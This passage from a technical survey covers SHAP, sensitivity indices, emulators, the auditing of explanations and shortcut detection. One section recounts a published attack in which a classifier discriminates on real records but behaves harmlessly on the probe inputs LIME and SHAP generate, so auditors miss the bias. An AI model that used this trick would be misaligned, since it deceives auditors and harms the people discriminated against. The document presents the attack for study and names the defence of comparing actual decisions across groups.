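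In practice, analysts use KernelSHAP, which approximates SHAP values by regression. Theorem 12 gives a similar guarantee for its output, with an error of less than d²(ε + η), where η measures how far the computed values are from those KernelSHAP would reach with unlimited data. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP's output differs from the true SHAP values. The analyst can sample from the extended distribution by shuffling each column of the data table separately, and then run the usual software on the shuffled table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend this to people who already use SHAP to discard features, but say that better methods exist for anyone free to choose.

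### Dependence that shuffling hides

The error in these theorems is an average over shuffled records, many of which may never occur. A model can ignore a feature on nearly all the shuffled records and still depend on it completely for real ones.

Suppose nine yes/no features always agree in the real data, with half the records all yes and half all no, while a tenth feature is an independent coin flip. The model outputs 1 if the nine features agree and the tenth is yes, and 0 otherwise. On real data, the output depends only on the tenth feature, and no function of the other nine can predict it better than guessing. But after shuffling each feature separately, the nine agree in only about one record in 256. A function that ignores the tenth feature can then predict the output with a mean squared error of only about 0.001.

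Ordinary SHAP does better here, because the mean absolute value for the tenth feature is 0.3 over the real records but at most about 0.03 over the shuffled ones. Shuffling therefore fixes the four-point example but creates a new problem in this one. When features are strongly dependent, neither score alone can show that a feature is irrelevant on real data. A more direct test is to train a second model to predict f's outputs from the other features and measure its error on real records that neither model has seen. A small error shows that the feature is not needed on that distribution, but a large one may only mean that the second model is poor.

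### Whether unrealistic inputs belong in an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should depend on impossible records. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend interventional SHAP on causal grounds. They argue that to find how one input affects the output, we should set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional SHAP does. Age and height are correlated in people, for example, but a model accepts any pair of values.

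Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. With observational SHAP, revealing X₂ first also reveals X₁, so the expected output moves from ½ to 0 or 1. X₂ comes first in half of the orders, so its SHAP value is −¼ or ¼, the same as that of X₁, even though f does not depend on X₂. Interventional SHAP gives X₂ zero and X₁ −½ or ½.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with the features in the model. This can help reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers excluded. But sharing credit also shrinks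 the scores of the features the model uses. If X₁ in Janzing and colleagues' example had nine identical copies, its observational SHAP value would be only 0.05 in size.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against basing explanations on unrealistic inputs. Training does not control a network's output on records unlike any it has seen, so such explanations may describe arbitrary behaviour. They tested this on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features. In a normal record, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1, but in an outlier the first five are readings of the opposite value. A model called an isolation forest learned to detect the outliers perfectly.

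A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while observational SHAP made far fewer errors. Interventional SHAP failed because it combines features from different records, which creates new outliers.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Interventional SHAP, averaged over the dataset, gave sex a score of zero in the adjusted network, while observational SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. Frye and colleagues consider the zero misleading because the adjusted network can infer sex from other features and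 keep the same bias. But the zero may still be accurate for the sex column, if changing only that entry no longer affects the prediction. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently can compare its predictions for the two groups.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of SHAP method should depend on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them, in order, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This test favours interventional SHAP by design, because the model was linear before a final transformation, and setting a feature to its average removes exactly its interventional SHAP value. It is still the relevant test for an applicant who can change one thing at a time.

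Observational SHAP did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational SHAP also gave credit to the dropped genes, and its ranking identified more of the 40 genes that affected the response.

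Other researchers look for a compromise between observational and interventional SHAP. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that observational values depend too heavily on the data distribution, and propose running interventional SHAP only on realistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) also proposes a compromise. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features influence which, so that changing a cause also changes its effects.

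The right way to test whether a feature is irrelevant depends on how someone plans to remove it. A bank that replaces one column with a constant and keeps its old model will create unusual records, so it needs to know how the model handles them. If the bank instead retrains the model without the column, it needs to know whether the remaining features contain the same information. It can test either plan by measuring how its decisions change.

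### Disguising a biased model

Because SHAP and LIME run a model on unrealistic inputs, a dishonest developer can give the model different behaviour there. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this with three datasets: 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each one, they wrote a classifier f that used only race or gender, and a harmless classifier ψ that used neither. They then trained a detector to tell real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate, and combined the three:

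e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise

The combined classifier e discriminates when applied to real people, but an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP mostly sees the behaviour of ψ. Slack and colleagues report that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test case.

Shuffling the columns would probably not expose such a classifier. If the features are strongly correlated, the detector should recognise most shuffled records as artificial and pass them to ψ. As in the ten-feature example, a dependence that is complete on real data would nearly disappear after shuffling.

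Later researchers have sought explanation methods that resist the attack. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the experiment on the Florida data and finds that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the bias better than either alone. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests its own explanation method on the same three datasets and describes it as invulnerable to the attack. However, the disguised models in that test are designed to mislead LIME and SHAP, so the test does not show how the new method would perform against a model designed to mislead it.

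*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a company can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact. An auditor can avoid this deception by comparing the model's actual decisions across groups. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, this comparison would reveal the discrimination immediately, because the decisions on real records depended only on race or gender.

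### What correlation does to variance-based indices

Sensitivity analysts face the same problem. With independent inputs, an input's first-order index can't exceed its total index. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, worked out what happens to f = X₁ + X₂X₃ when X₁ and X₃ are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and the same means and variances as before, their formulas give:

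| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| X₃ | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first-order index of X₃ rises from 0 to 0.32 because knowing X₃ now provides information about X₁. The total index of X₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.18 because it measures the variance that remains once we know all the other inputs, and we can now predict most of the variation in X₁ from X₃. So a low total index no longer means that we can safely hold an input constant. Fixing X₁ at zero while X₂ and X₃ vary as before changes the output by 1 in root mean square, as it did without the correlation.

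A first-order index above the total index can also be a sign of a faulty estimate. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) combines three metrics into a score for how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI models. One metric, which compares how often an organisation reads stored prompt text with how often it stores new text, had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48.

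Wong and colleagues attribute this to the metric's correlation of −0.30 with another of the three, and advise treating the indices as approximate. But they also write that their procedure samples each metric separately from its own distribution. This makes the sampled inputs independent, even if the original data are correlated, so the true first-order index can't exceed the total. Estimation error is therefore a more likely cause. In the table above, the inputs do vary together, and the true first-order index does exceed the total.

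Besides treating correlated inputs as a single block, analysts can report additional indices for each input, some that include the effects of its correlations and some that exclude them. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), there is no agreed way to split the variance when inputs are dependent.

Shapley effects are never negative and still add up to 1, but they can be positive for an input that the model never uses. For f = X₁, an unused X₂ with a correlation of 0.8 has a Shapley effect of 0.32. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, call this "Shapley's joke" and propose an alternative that gives such an input zero. With two inputs, their method divides the variance in proportion to the total indices, which here are 0.36 for X₁ and 0 for X₂,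 so it assigns all the variance to X₁. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends computing both measures, because a large Shapley effect with a proportional marginal effect of zero indicates that an input matters only through its correlations.

Dependence between inputs also makes it risky to discard several at once, because a group's total index can exceed the sum of its members' total indices. This happens when two columns are identical and the output depends only on their shared value. Each column has a total index of zero because the other can replace it, but the pair has a total index of 1. An analyst dropping several columns therefore has to test them as a group, or remove one at a time and recompute the indices after each removal.

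## How many model runs does a global claim cost?

To test directly whether an input matters, an analyst has to run the model again with that input changed, so the number of runs needed for a global claim usually grows with the number of inputs. For k inputs, Morris's method takes r(k + 1) runs, because it runs the model once at each of r random base points and then once more per input from each base point. Estimating the first-order and total indices of all k inputs takes N(k + 2) runs, where N is the size of the random sample.

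### From two random tables to an index

A standard way to estimate both indices, named after Michiel Jansen, goes as follows:

1. Draw two separate random tables, A and B. Each has N rows and k columns, and each row is a complete input for the model.
2. Run the model on every row of both tables, which takes 2N runs.
3. For each input i, make a copy of A in which column i comes from B. Run the model on every row of each copy, which takes another kN runs.
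4. Compare the outputs row by row.

Let aⱼ and bⱼ be row j of A and B, let cⱼ be row j of the copy for input i, and let V be the variance of the outputs. The estimates are:

Tᵢ ≈ Σⱼ [f(aⱼ) − f(cⱼ)]² / (2NV)

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σⱼ [f(bⱼ) − f(cⱼ)]² / (2NV)

Rows aⱼ and cⱼ differ only in input i, so the total index measures how much the output changes when that input gets a new value. Rows bⱼ and cⱼ share only input i. If that input determined the output, the two outputs would be equal and Sᵢ would be 1. If it explained nothing on its own, the average squared difference between the outputs would be 2V, the same as for two unrelated rows, and Sᵢ would be 0. An analyst who wants only total indices can skip the runs on B, leaving N(k + 1) runs.

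The error of both estimates shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. For X₂ in the function X₁ + X₂X₃, with means of 0, the standard error of the total index is about 1.4/√N if we treat V as known. The true value is 0.5, and the standard error is 0.32 at N = 20 and 0.045 at N = 1,000. An input that the model ignores gets an estimated total index of exactly zero at any N, because every squared difference is zero. First-order estimates lack this property. X₂ has a true first-order index of 0, but its estimate at N = 1,000 has a standard error of 0.06 and will often be negative.

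The same runs can serve for both screening and measurement. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) recommends a radial design, which changes each input separately from a random base point, then repeats this from other random base points. Rows aⱼ and cⱼ above form such a design. An analyst can begin with a few base points to find the inputs that clearly matter, then add more until the total indices are precise enough. A one-at-a-time analysis is a radial design with a single base point, so modellers who have already run one can add base points instead of starting again.

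### A prompt of a thousand tokens

Suppose we want to know which tokens in a 1,000-token prompt affect a language model's output, and we vary the tokens by masking them at random. The runs add up as follows:

| Design | Runs | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Morris's method, r = 20 | 20,020 | 20 million |
| First-order and total indices, N = 1,000 | 1,002,000 | 1 billion |
| The same indices for ten passages of 100 tokens | 12,000 | 12 million |

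At one dollar per million tokens, the three designs would cost about $20, $1,000 and $12. But each design describes only how the model responds to masks of a single prompt. Repeating the million-run design for 1,000 prompts would take a billion runs and cost $1 million. The cost is much lower for features that keep their meaning from one prompt to the next, such as the customer's name and the description of the fault in a complaint. Each row of the table can then be a different complaint, so the N rows already cover the variation between complaints.

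Grouping tokens into passages saves runs because the analyst replaces each passage as a single input, but the result doesn't show which tokens in a passage matter. Grouping also hides interactions within a passage, since these count as part of the passage's own effect. If we group X₂ with X₃ in the worked function, the pair has a first-order index of 0.5 and a total index of 0.5, so the model looks additive. Using a single on/off switch for each passage can also hide effects that cancel. If one sentence raises a score by 2 and another in the same passage lowers it by 2, switching both off together changes nothing. Masking the tokens within the passage independently avoids this cancellation.

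Grouping works well for ruling inputs out. A group's total index is at least as large as that of any member, so if a passage's total index is near zero, the analyst can rule out all 100 of its tokens. Only the passages that matter need to be split. Suppose three tokens matter, each in a different passage. With N = 1,000, the total indices of the ten passages take 11,000 runs. Testing ten smaller groups within each of the three passages takes another 30,000 runs in total, and testing the 30 tokens in the three groups that matter takes 30,000 more. The total of 71,000 is about 7% of the runs needed to test every token. This reduction disappears if most passages contain important tokens.

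### Replacing a slow model with an emulator

Climate modellers often can't do even 12,000 runs. In *Emulation of a complex global aerosol model to quantify sensitivity*, Lee, Carslaw and colleagues (2011) studied GLOMAP, a model of airborne particles. Running it 80 times took nearly 15 days on 32 processor cores. For their eight uncertain parameters, the design with N = 1,000 would take 10,000 runs, or about five years on the same cores. They instead estimated the indices from the output of an emulator.

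They used 80 runs, following a rule of thumb of ten per parameter. To choose the runs, they used a Latin hypercube, which divides each parameter's range into as many equal intervals as there are runs and places exactly one run in each interval. Among such designs, they chose one that keeps the runs as far apart as possible.

They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output at a new point from the runs around it. In its simplest form, the prediction is:

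g(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢⱼ)² / 2ℓᵢ²)

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of parameter i in run j, and the weights wⱼ make g match the model exactly at every completed run. The length ℓᵢ, estimated from the runs, is roughly how far parameter i must move before the output changes much. The method also gives each prediction a margin of error, which widens with distance from the completed runs. The method assumes the model is smooth, so that each run is informative about the output at nearby parameter values.

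To test the emulator, Lee and colleagues made 24 more runs of GLOMAP, 8 close to the original runs and 16 farther away. They looked at the concentration of cloud condensation nuclei, the particles on which cloud droplets form, over London and over a remote part of the Pacific. For London, all but one of the results fell within the emulator's 95% margins. They could then sample the emulator as often as they liked.

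Near the surface in London, the eight parameters acting individually explained 95% of the variance, and sulphur emissions alone explained 79%. Over the Pacific, individual parameters explained 80% and interactions the other 20%. The size at which rain removes particles had a first-order index of 2% there but a total index of 12%, while the indices for sulphur emissions were 0.4% and 6%. Higher in the atmosphere over the Pacific, interactions explained up to 40% of the variance. An earlier study changed the same eight parameters one at a time, so it could not detect these interactions. Pooling explanations from both places into one worldwide ranking would describe neither London nor the Pacific correctly.

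Lee, Pringle and colleagues (2013), in *The magnitude and causes of uncertainty in global model simulations*, extended the method to 28 parameters, whose ranges six experts had agreed on. They fitted a separate emulator for every grid cell and month, using 168 runs to build the emulators and 84 to test them. In most cells, more than 90% of the test runs fell within the 95% margins. Interactions generally explained less than 20% of the variance, a smaller share than in their 2012 study of eight parameters. Lee and colleagues think the same interactions were still present but contributed a smaller share of the uncertainty.

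They also caution against assuming that a process can be removed because its index is low. About a third of the world's cloud condensation nuclei come from particles that form high in the atmosphere, yet uncertainty in the rate of formation there contributed almost nothing to the variance near the cloud base. The experts' range for this rate went down to a hundredth of its standard value but not to zero, so the analysis did not test removal. The same applies to a network component that has nearly the same activation on every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt changes little, so its index is close to zero, but the network may fail if a researcher sets the activation to zero.

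For a model of the whole climate, even a few hundred runs may be too many. Tezaur, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis using the ultra-low resolution Energy Exascale Earth System Model*, therefore used a coarse version of a US government model that takes less than a hundredth of the usual computation. They varied nine parameters (ten in the preprint's abstract) and measured six features of the Arctic climate, including the extent of sea ice. They launched 212 simulations of 75 years each with randomly chosen parameter values, but only 138 finished. They fitted their emulators to these 138 runs and the baseline run, which together had taken about a million processor hours.

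Four parameters that control clouds had the most influence on all six outputs. In one case, a cloud parameter had a first-order index below 3% and a total index above 20%. Tezaur and colleagues found no strong interactions among three or more parameters, so interactions between pairs account for most of the difference between the two indices. An earlier study of a related model had used Morris's method with five parameters and 24 runs, enough for four base points. Elementary effects from four points can indicate a possible interaction but can't measure its share of the variance.

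### What an emulator can get wrong

The indices in these studies describe the emulator, and they apply to the climate model only as far as the emulator matches it. In 2013, Lee and colleagues found that some of their emulators predicted negative particle concentrations, which are physically impossible. They considered the affected region too small to change the indices.

The failed test in London, in 2011, was more serious because the emulator's margin of error there was very narrow. All eight parameters were at their lowest values in that run. Eight more runs with every parameter in the bottom 5% of its range confirmed that GLOMAP behaves differently in this corner, where lower sulphur emissions can lead to more particles instead of fewer. The corner makes up about one part in 26 billion of the parameter space, so a well-spread set of 80 runs has almost no chance of landing in it. Lee and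 colleagues had grounds to dismiss the corner because the particle concentrations there don't match atmospheric observations. A safety auditor couldn't dismiss a strange output from a language model this way, since a user might receive it.

An emulator's average error also limits which irrelevance claims it can support. Suppose the emulator g ignores input i completely. Then any effect of Xᵢ on the real model must be part of the emulator's error, which gives:

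Tᵢ ≤ E[(f − g)²] / Var(f)

If the emulator misses 5% of the output's variance, an input it ignores could still have a total index as high as 0.05. Sampling the emulator a million times would not lower this limit. Tezaur and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by computing the indices for 1,000 random functions consistent with their runs, which gave a range for each index. They advise against ranking two parameters whose ranges overlap.

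Those ranges don't include errors from other sources. More than a third of the planned simulations failed to finish, and if the failures were concentrated in certain combinations of parameters, the emulator had little data on those combinations. The coarse model also differs from the standard one. In most of its runs, Arctic sea ice extent peaked in April, a month later than in the standard model and in observations. Similarly, when researchers apply results from a small language model to a larger one, the two models may behave differently.

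### Do networks need emulators?

Neural networks have nearly the opposite problem, because a single run is quick but there are many inputs. Lee and colleagues call emulation redundant for a model that runs quickly, since analysts can sample the model itself. A million runs of a language model may cost about $1,000, as in the example above, and the results have no emulator error.

Gaussian processes also become less useful as the number of inputs grows. Two random points in an eight-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are typically about 1.1 apart, with a standard deviation of around 0.24, so some completed runs are much closer to a new point than others. In 1,000 dimensions, the typical distance is 12.9 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24. Every completed run is then almost equally far from a new point, and the emulator has no nearby runs to predict from unless only a few of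 the inputs matter. Tokens are also either masked or present, so there is no smooth path between the two.

Emulators for text therefore tend to rely on other assumptions. ProxySPEX works well only if a few groups of words account for most of the output, and LIME only if the words barely interact. Both emulate how the model responds when words in a single text are masked, so a global claim still requires sampling many texts.

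The climate modellers' method may suit cases where each run takes a lot of time or labour and only a few things vary. For example, an AI agent might spend hours on a programming task, or people might have to grade every output by hand. If a developer wants to know how ten settings, such as the time limit and the number of tools, affect an agent's success rate, it could be sensible to start with a hundred runs spread across the possible settings and fit an emulator to the results. But success varies by chance between attempts, so the emulator would have to smooth over this noise instead of matching every run exactly.

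### Checking explanations without access to the model

So far, the analyst has been free to choose the inputs. A bank's customers usually can't run the model on new cases, but they can compare the decisions and explanations they received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many of these decisions and explanations an auditor needs to check whether the explanations fit the model.

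Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation at x as a region Rₓ around x together with a simple classifier gₓ that is supposed to agree with the model inside the region. For example, an explanation might be that the bank refuses everyone with an income below £20,000 and debts above £5,000. Its local loss is the share of applicants in the region for whom gₓ and the model disagree. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and estimates the share of all applicants whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. They prefer this measure to the average loss, which can be the same for a few terrible explanations as for many mediocre ones.

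The number of cases needed depends mainly on locality, λ. This is the smallest probability, over all the explanations, that a random applicant falls inside the explained region. An auditor can check an explanation only against other applicants in its region, so if λ is one in a million, the auditor may have to search a million applicants to find one who falls inside it.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove limits in both directions. Let ε₁ be the tolerated relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the tolerated error in the estimated share. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, an auditor can succeed with this many cases:

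1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The method splits the cases in half and uses one half to test the explanations for the other. If each region covers at least 1% of applicants, and γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.05, the formula gives about 250,000 cases.

In the other direction, they show that for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations on which it fails at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than:

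c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small tolerances, the required number therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, as the upper limit does. This is a worst-case result, so some explanations with small regions may be easier to check.

Regions can become extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three nested spheres, where the model outputs 1 on the inner and outer spheres and −1 on the middle one. A linear explanation has to separate these curved layers with a flat boundary, which is possible only within a small patch. They prove that, at any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. With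 20 features, this bound is less than one part in a billion. With 100, it is about one part in 10⁴⁷, so no feasible sample would include a second point in the same region.

They argue that gradient explanations and LIME have similarly small regions on images, because a linear model fitted around one photograph would hardly work for another. This is plausible, but they don't measure the regions. They expect rule-based explanations of tables with few columns to be easier to check. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP values because they don't come with a region or a local classifier.

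An auditor who can run the model can generate inputs in a region instead of waiting for applicants who fall in it. About 400 such inputs are enough to estimate the region's local loss to within five percentage points, however small the region is. It is still difficult to make these inputs realistic, which matters because the loss is defined over real applicants. A low loss would show only that the explanations match the model's decisions, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that an explanation can match them and still mislead.

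### When the global question is easier

With full access to a network's weights, an auditor could in principle prove a claim about every possible input instead of sampling. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study how hard this is for networks with yes/no inputs and outputs. A set of features is a sufficient reason for one decision if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the same output, whatever values the others take. It is a global sufficient reason if this holds for every input. The output then never depends on any feature outside the set, which is the strictest sense in which those features can be irrelevant.

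Their results for neural networks are:

| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does fixing this set of features guarantee the output? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Does some set of at most m features guarantee it? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
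| For what share of the other features' values does the output stay the same? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

One counterexample proves that the answer to a coNP-complete question is no. But unless P = NP, no method can always settle such a question in polynomial time. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete and Π₂ᴾ-complete questions are harder still. If they are right, finding a small sufficient set and identifying a redundant feature are easier for all inputs than for one.

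When both inputs to an OR function are 1, either one guarantees an output of 1, so the decision has two minimal sufficient reasons. With n features, the number of minimal sufficient reasons for one decision can grow roughly as 2ⁿ/√n, and finding the smallest may mean searching through a great many sets. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, which for OR consists of both inputs. An analyst can find it by considering the features one at a time, in any order, and dropping each one that isn't needed to determine the output. For 1,000 features, this takes 1,000 calls to a verification program, though each call may be very slow.

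Necessary features are easier to identify for one input than for all inputs. A feature is necessary for a decision if changing it alone reverses the output, which takes two runs to check. To be globally necessary, changing it must reverse the output for every input. For linear models, unlike deeper networks, finding a small sufficient set takes polynomial time for one input but is coNP-complete for all inputs.

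The advantage of the global question depends on "all inputs" including combinations that never occur in practice. If a model relies on a value that two columns share in every real record, either column is sufficient without the other on those records, so there are two minimal sets instead of one. With many such duplicates, the number of minimal sets can again grow exponentially.

These are worst-case results for exact answers, and an approximate answer can take far less work. Calculating the exact share of cases in which a fixed set of features preserves the output is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any other question in the table. But 10,000 random completions are enough to estimate that share to within about one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features the model has.

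## Have pooled attributions found real faults in models, and what have they missed?

Analysts often use attributions to look for faults in a model rather than to measure influence. They usually look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with the task. Researchers call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. High test accuracy can't rule out a shortcut, because the test data usually contain it too.

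### Clustering heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that applies a linear rule to statistics of small image patches. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

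To explain each prediction, they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its score Rⱼ among the units that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to unit j. The scores that reach the pixels add up to the output and form a heatmap. For horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag that the benchmark's creators had overlooked.

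Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Check the eigenvalues from this calculation, where a large gap indicates well-separated groups, and inspect those groups by eye.

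For the older classifier, the horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One focused on horses and riders, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, one on the tag in portrait photographs, and one on the tag in landscape photographs. Experiments confirmed that the tag affected the older classifier's predictions. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier labelled the car a horse.

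The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so the aeroplane images are better evidence that clustering is useful. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. The padding around an aeroplane is usually plain blue. Clustering revealed a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding, a pattern the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

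### What an average hides

Suppose that being self-employed raises a loan model's score by 1 for half of the applicants and lowers it by 1 for the other half. The mean attribution is 0, and the mean absolute attribution is 1, the same as for a feature that raises everyone's score by 1. Clustering the attributions would separate the two groups, and an analyst could then look for what distinguishes them. If everyone in the group with lowered scores rents their home, the model penalises self-employed renters, which neither mean reveals.

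Clustering is well suited to existence claims because each group comes with examples to test, and a misleading group only wastes an experiment. It provides much weaker evidence for rate claims because a group's size depends on the choice of images and the clustering settings, and a highlighted tag does not show that the prediction would change without it. Finding no suspicious group also does not show that a model is free of shortcuts. The method compares heatmaps position by position, which is probably why the tag produced separate groups for portrait and landscape images. A tag that appeared in random places might not produce a group at all.

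An average can still reveal a fault whose attributions have the same sign and position in many images. For example, the older classifier's average heatmap for horses was bright in the corner where the tag appeared.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in models that learn from images without labels for a particular task. Developers use such models to turn an image x into a list of numbers Φ(x), then train classifiers on those numbers, so a shortcut in the first model can affect many others. They explained why a model treats two images as similar, rather than clustering heatmaps. They measured similarity by the dot product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) and used an extension of LRP to divide it among pairs of regions, one from each image.

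One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which is trained on medical images and their captions. A classifier built on it detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the positive and negative classes. The 70 negative test images came from two collections. The classifier made no errors on the 45 from the first but wrongly flagged 40% of the 25 from the second, which also supplied all the positive images. The overall false alarm rate of 14% hid this difference. The explanations showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both images had text printed on them. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that this made it hard for the classifier to tell positive from negative images within the second collection.

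Kauffmann and colleagues tested other shortcuts more directly. CLIP, a general-purpose model, relied on a logo in the corner of photographs of garbage trucks, so they added the logo to every truck image. D2Neighbors is one of two further models that detect manufacturing defects by comparing a product's image with images of sound products. Attributions averaged over all the defective images showed that it relied partly on very fine detail, which is mostly noise. The team therefore switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths this detail away.

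| Model | Original images | Changed images | Changed images after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, accuracy on trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, F1 score on defects | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, F1 score on defects | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The F1 score combines missed defects and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. D2Neighbors went from missing 4% of defects to missing 26%, even though the new images were of better quality. The repairs are further evidence that the diagnosis was right. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that respond most to text restored the model's accuracy, and blurring the input did the same for the defect detectors.

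The evidence from photographs of fish is less clear. Several models responded to the people in the pictures rather than the fish. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, the accuracy of the BarlowTwins model fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. But an ordinary supervised network also lost two percentage points, so these pictures may be somewhat harder.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

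In these studies, the images contained the shortcut, and experts in explanation methods recognised it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a shortcut in the training images for one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

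To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the class with the shortcut, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every shortcut and class. They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate similarity. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

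| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty and normal models, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

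Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as it works backwards. All three methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also, less strongly, when the model ignored it. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it without an experiment like the one with the sports car. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

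Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the untagged images that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to an unknown shortcut. The high similarity for guided backpropagation supports this. The gradient and integrated gradients scores are low enough to suggest that the two models' heatmaps look different, but those differences can't identify a tag that isn't in the image. Pooling has the same limit, so if a developer has removed all tagged images from the test set, clustering more heatmaps won't reveal the tag.

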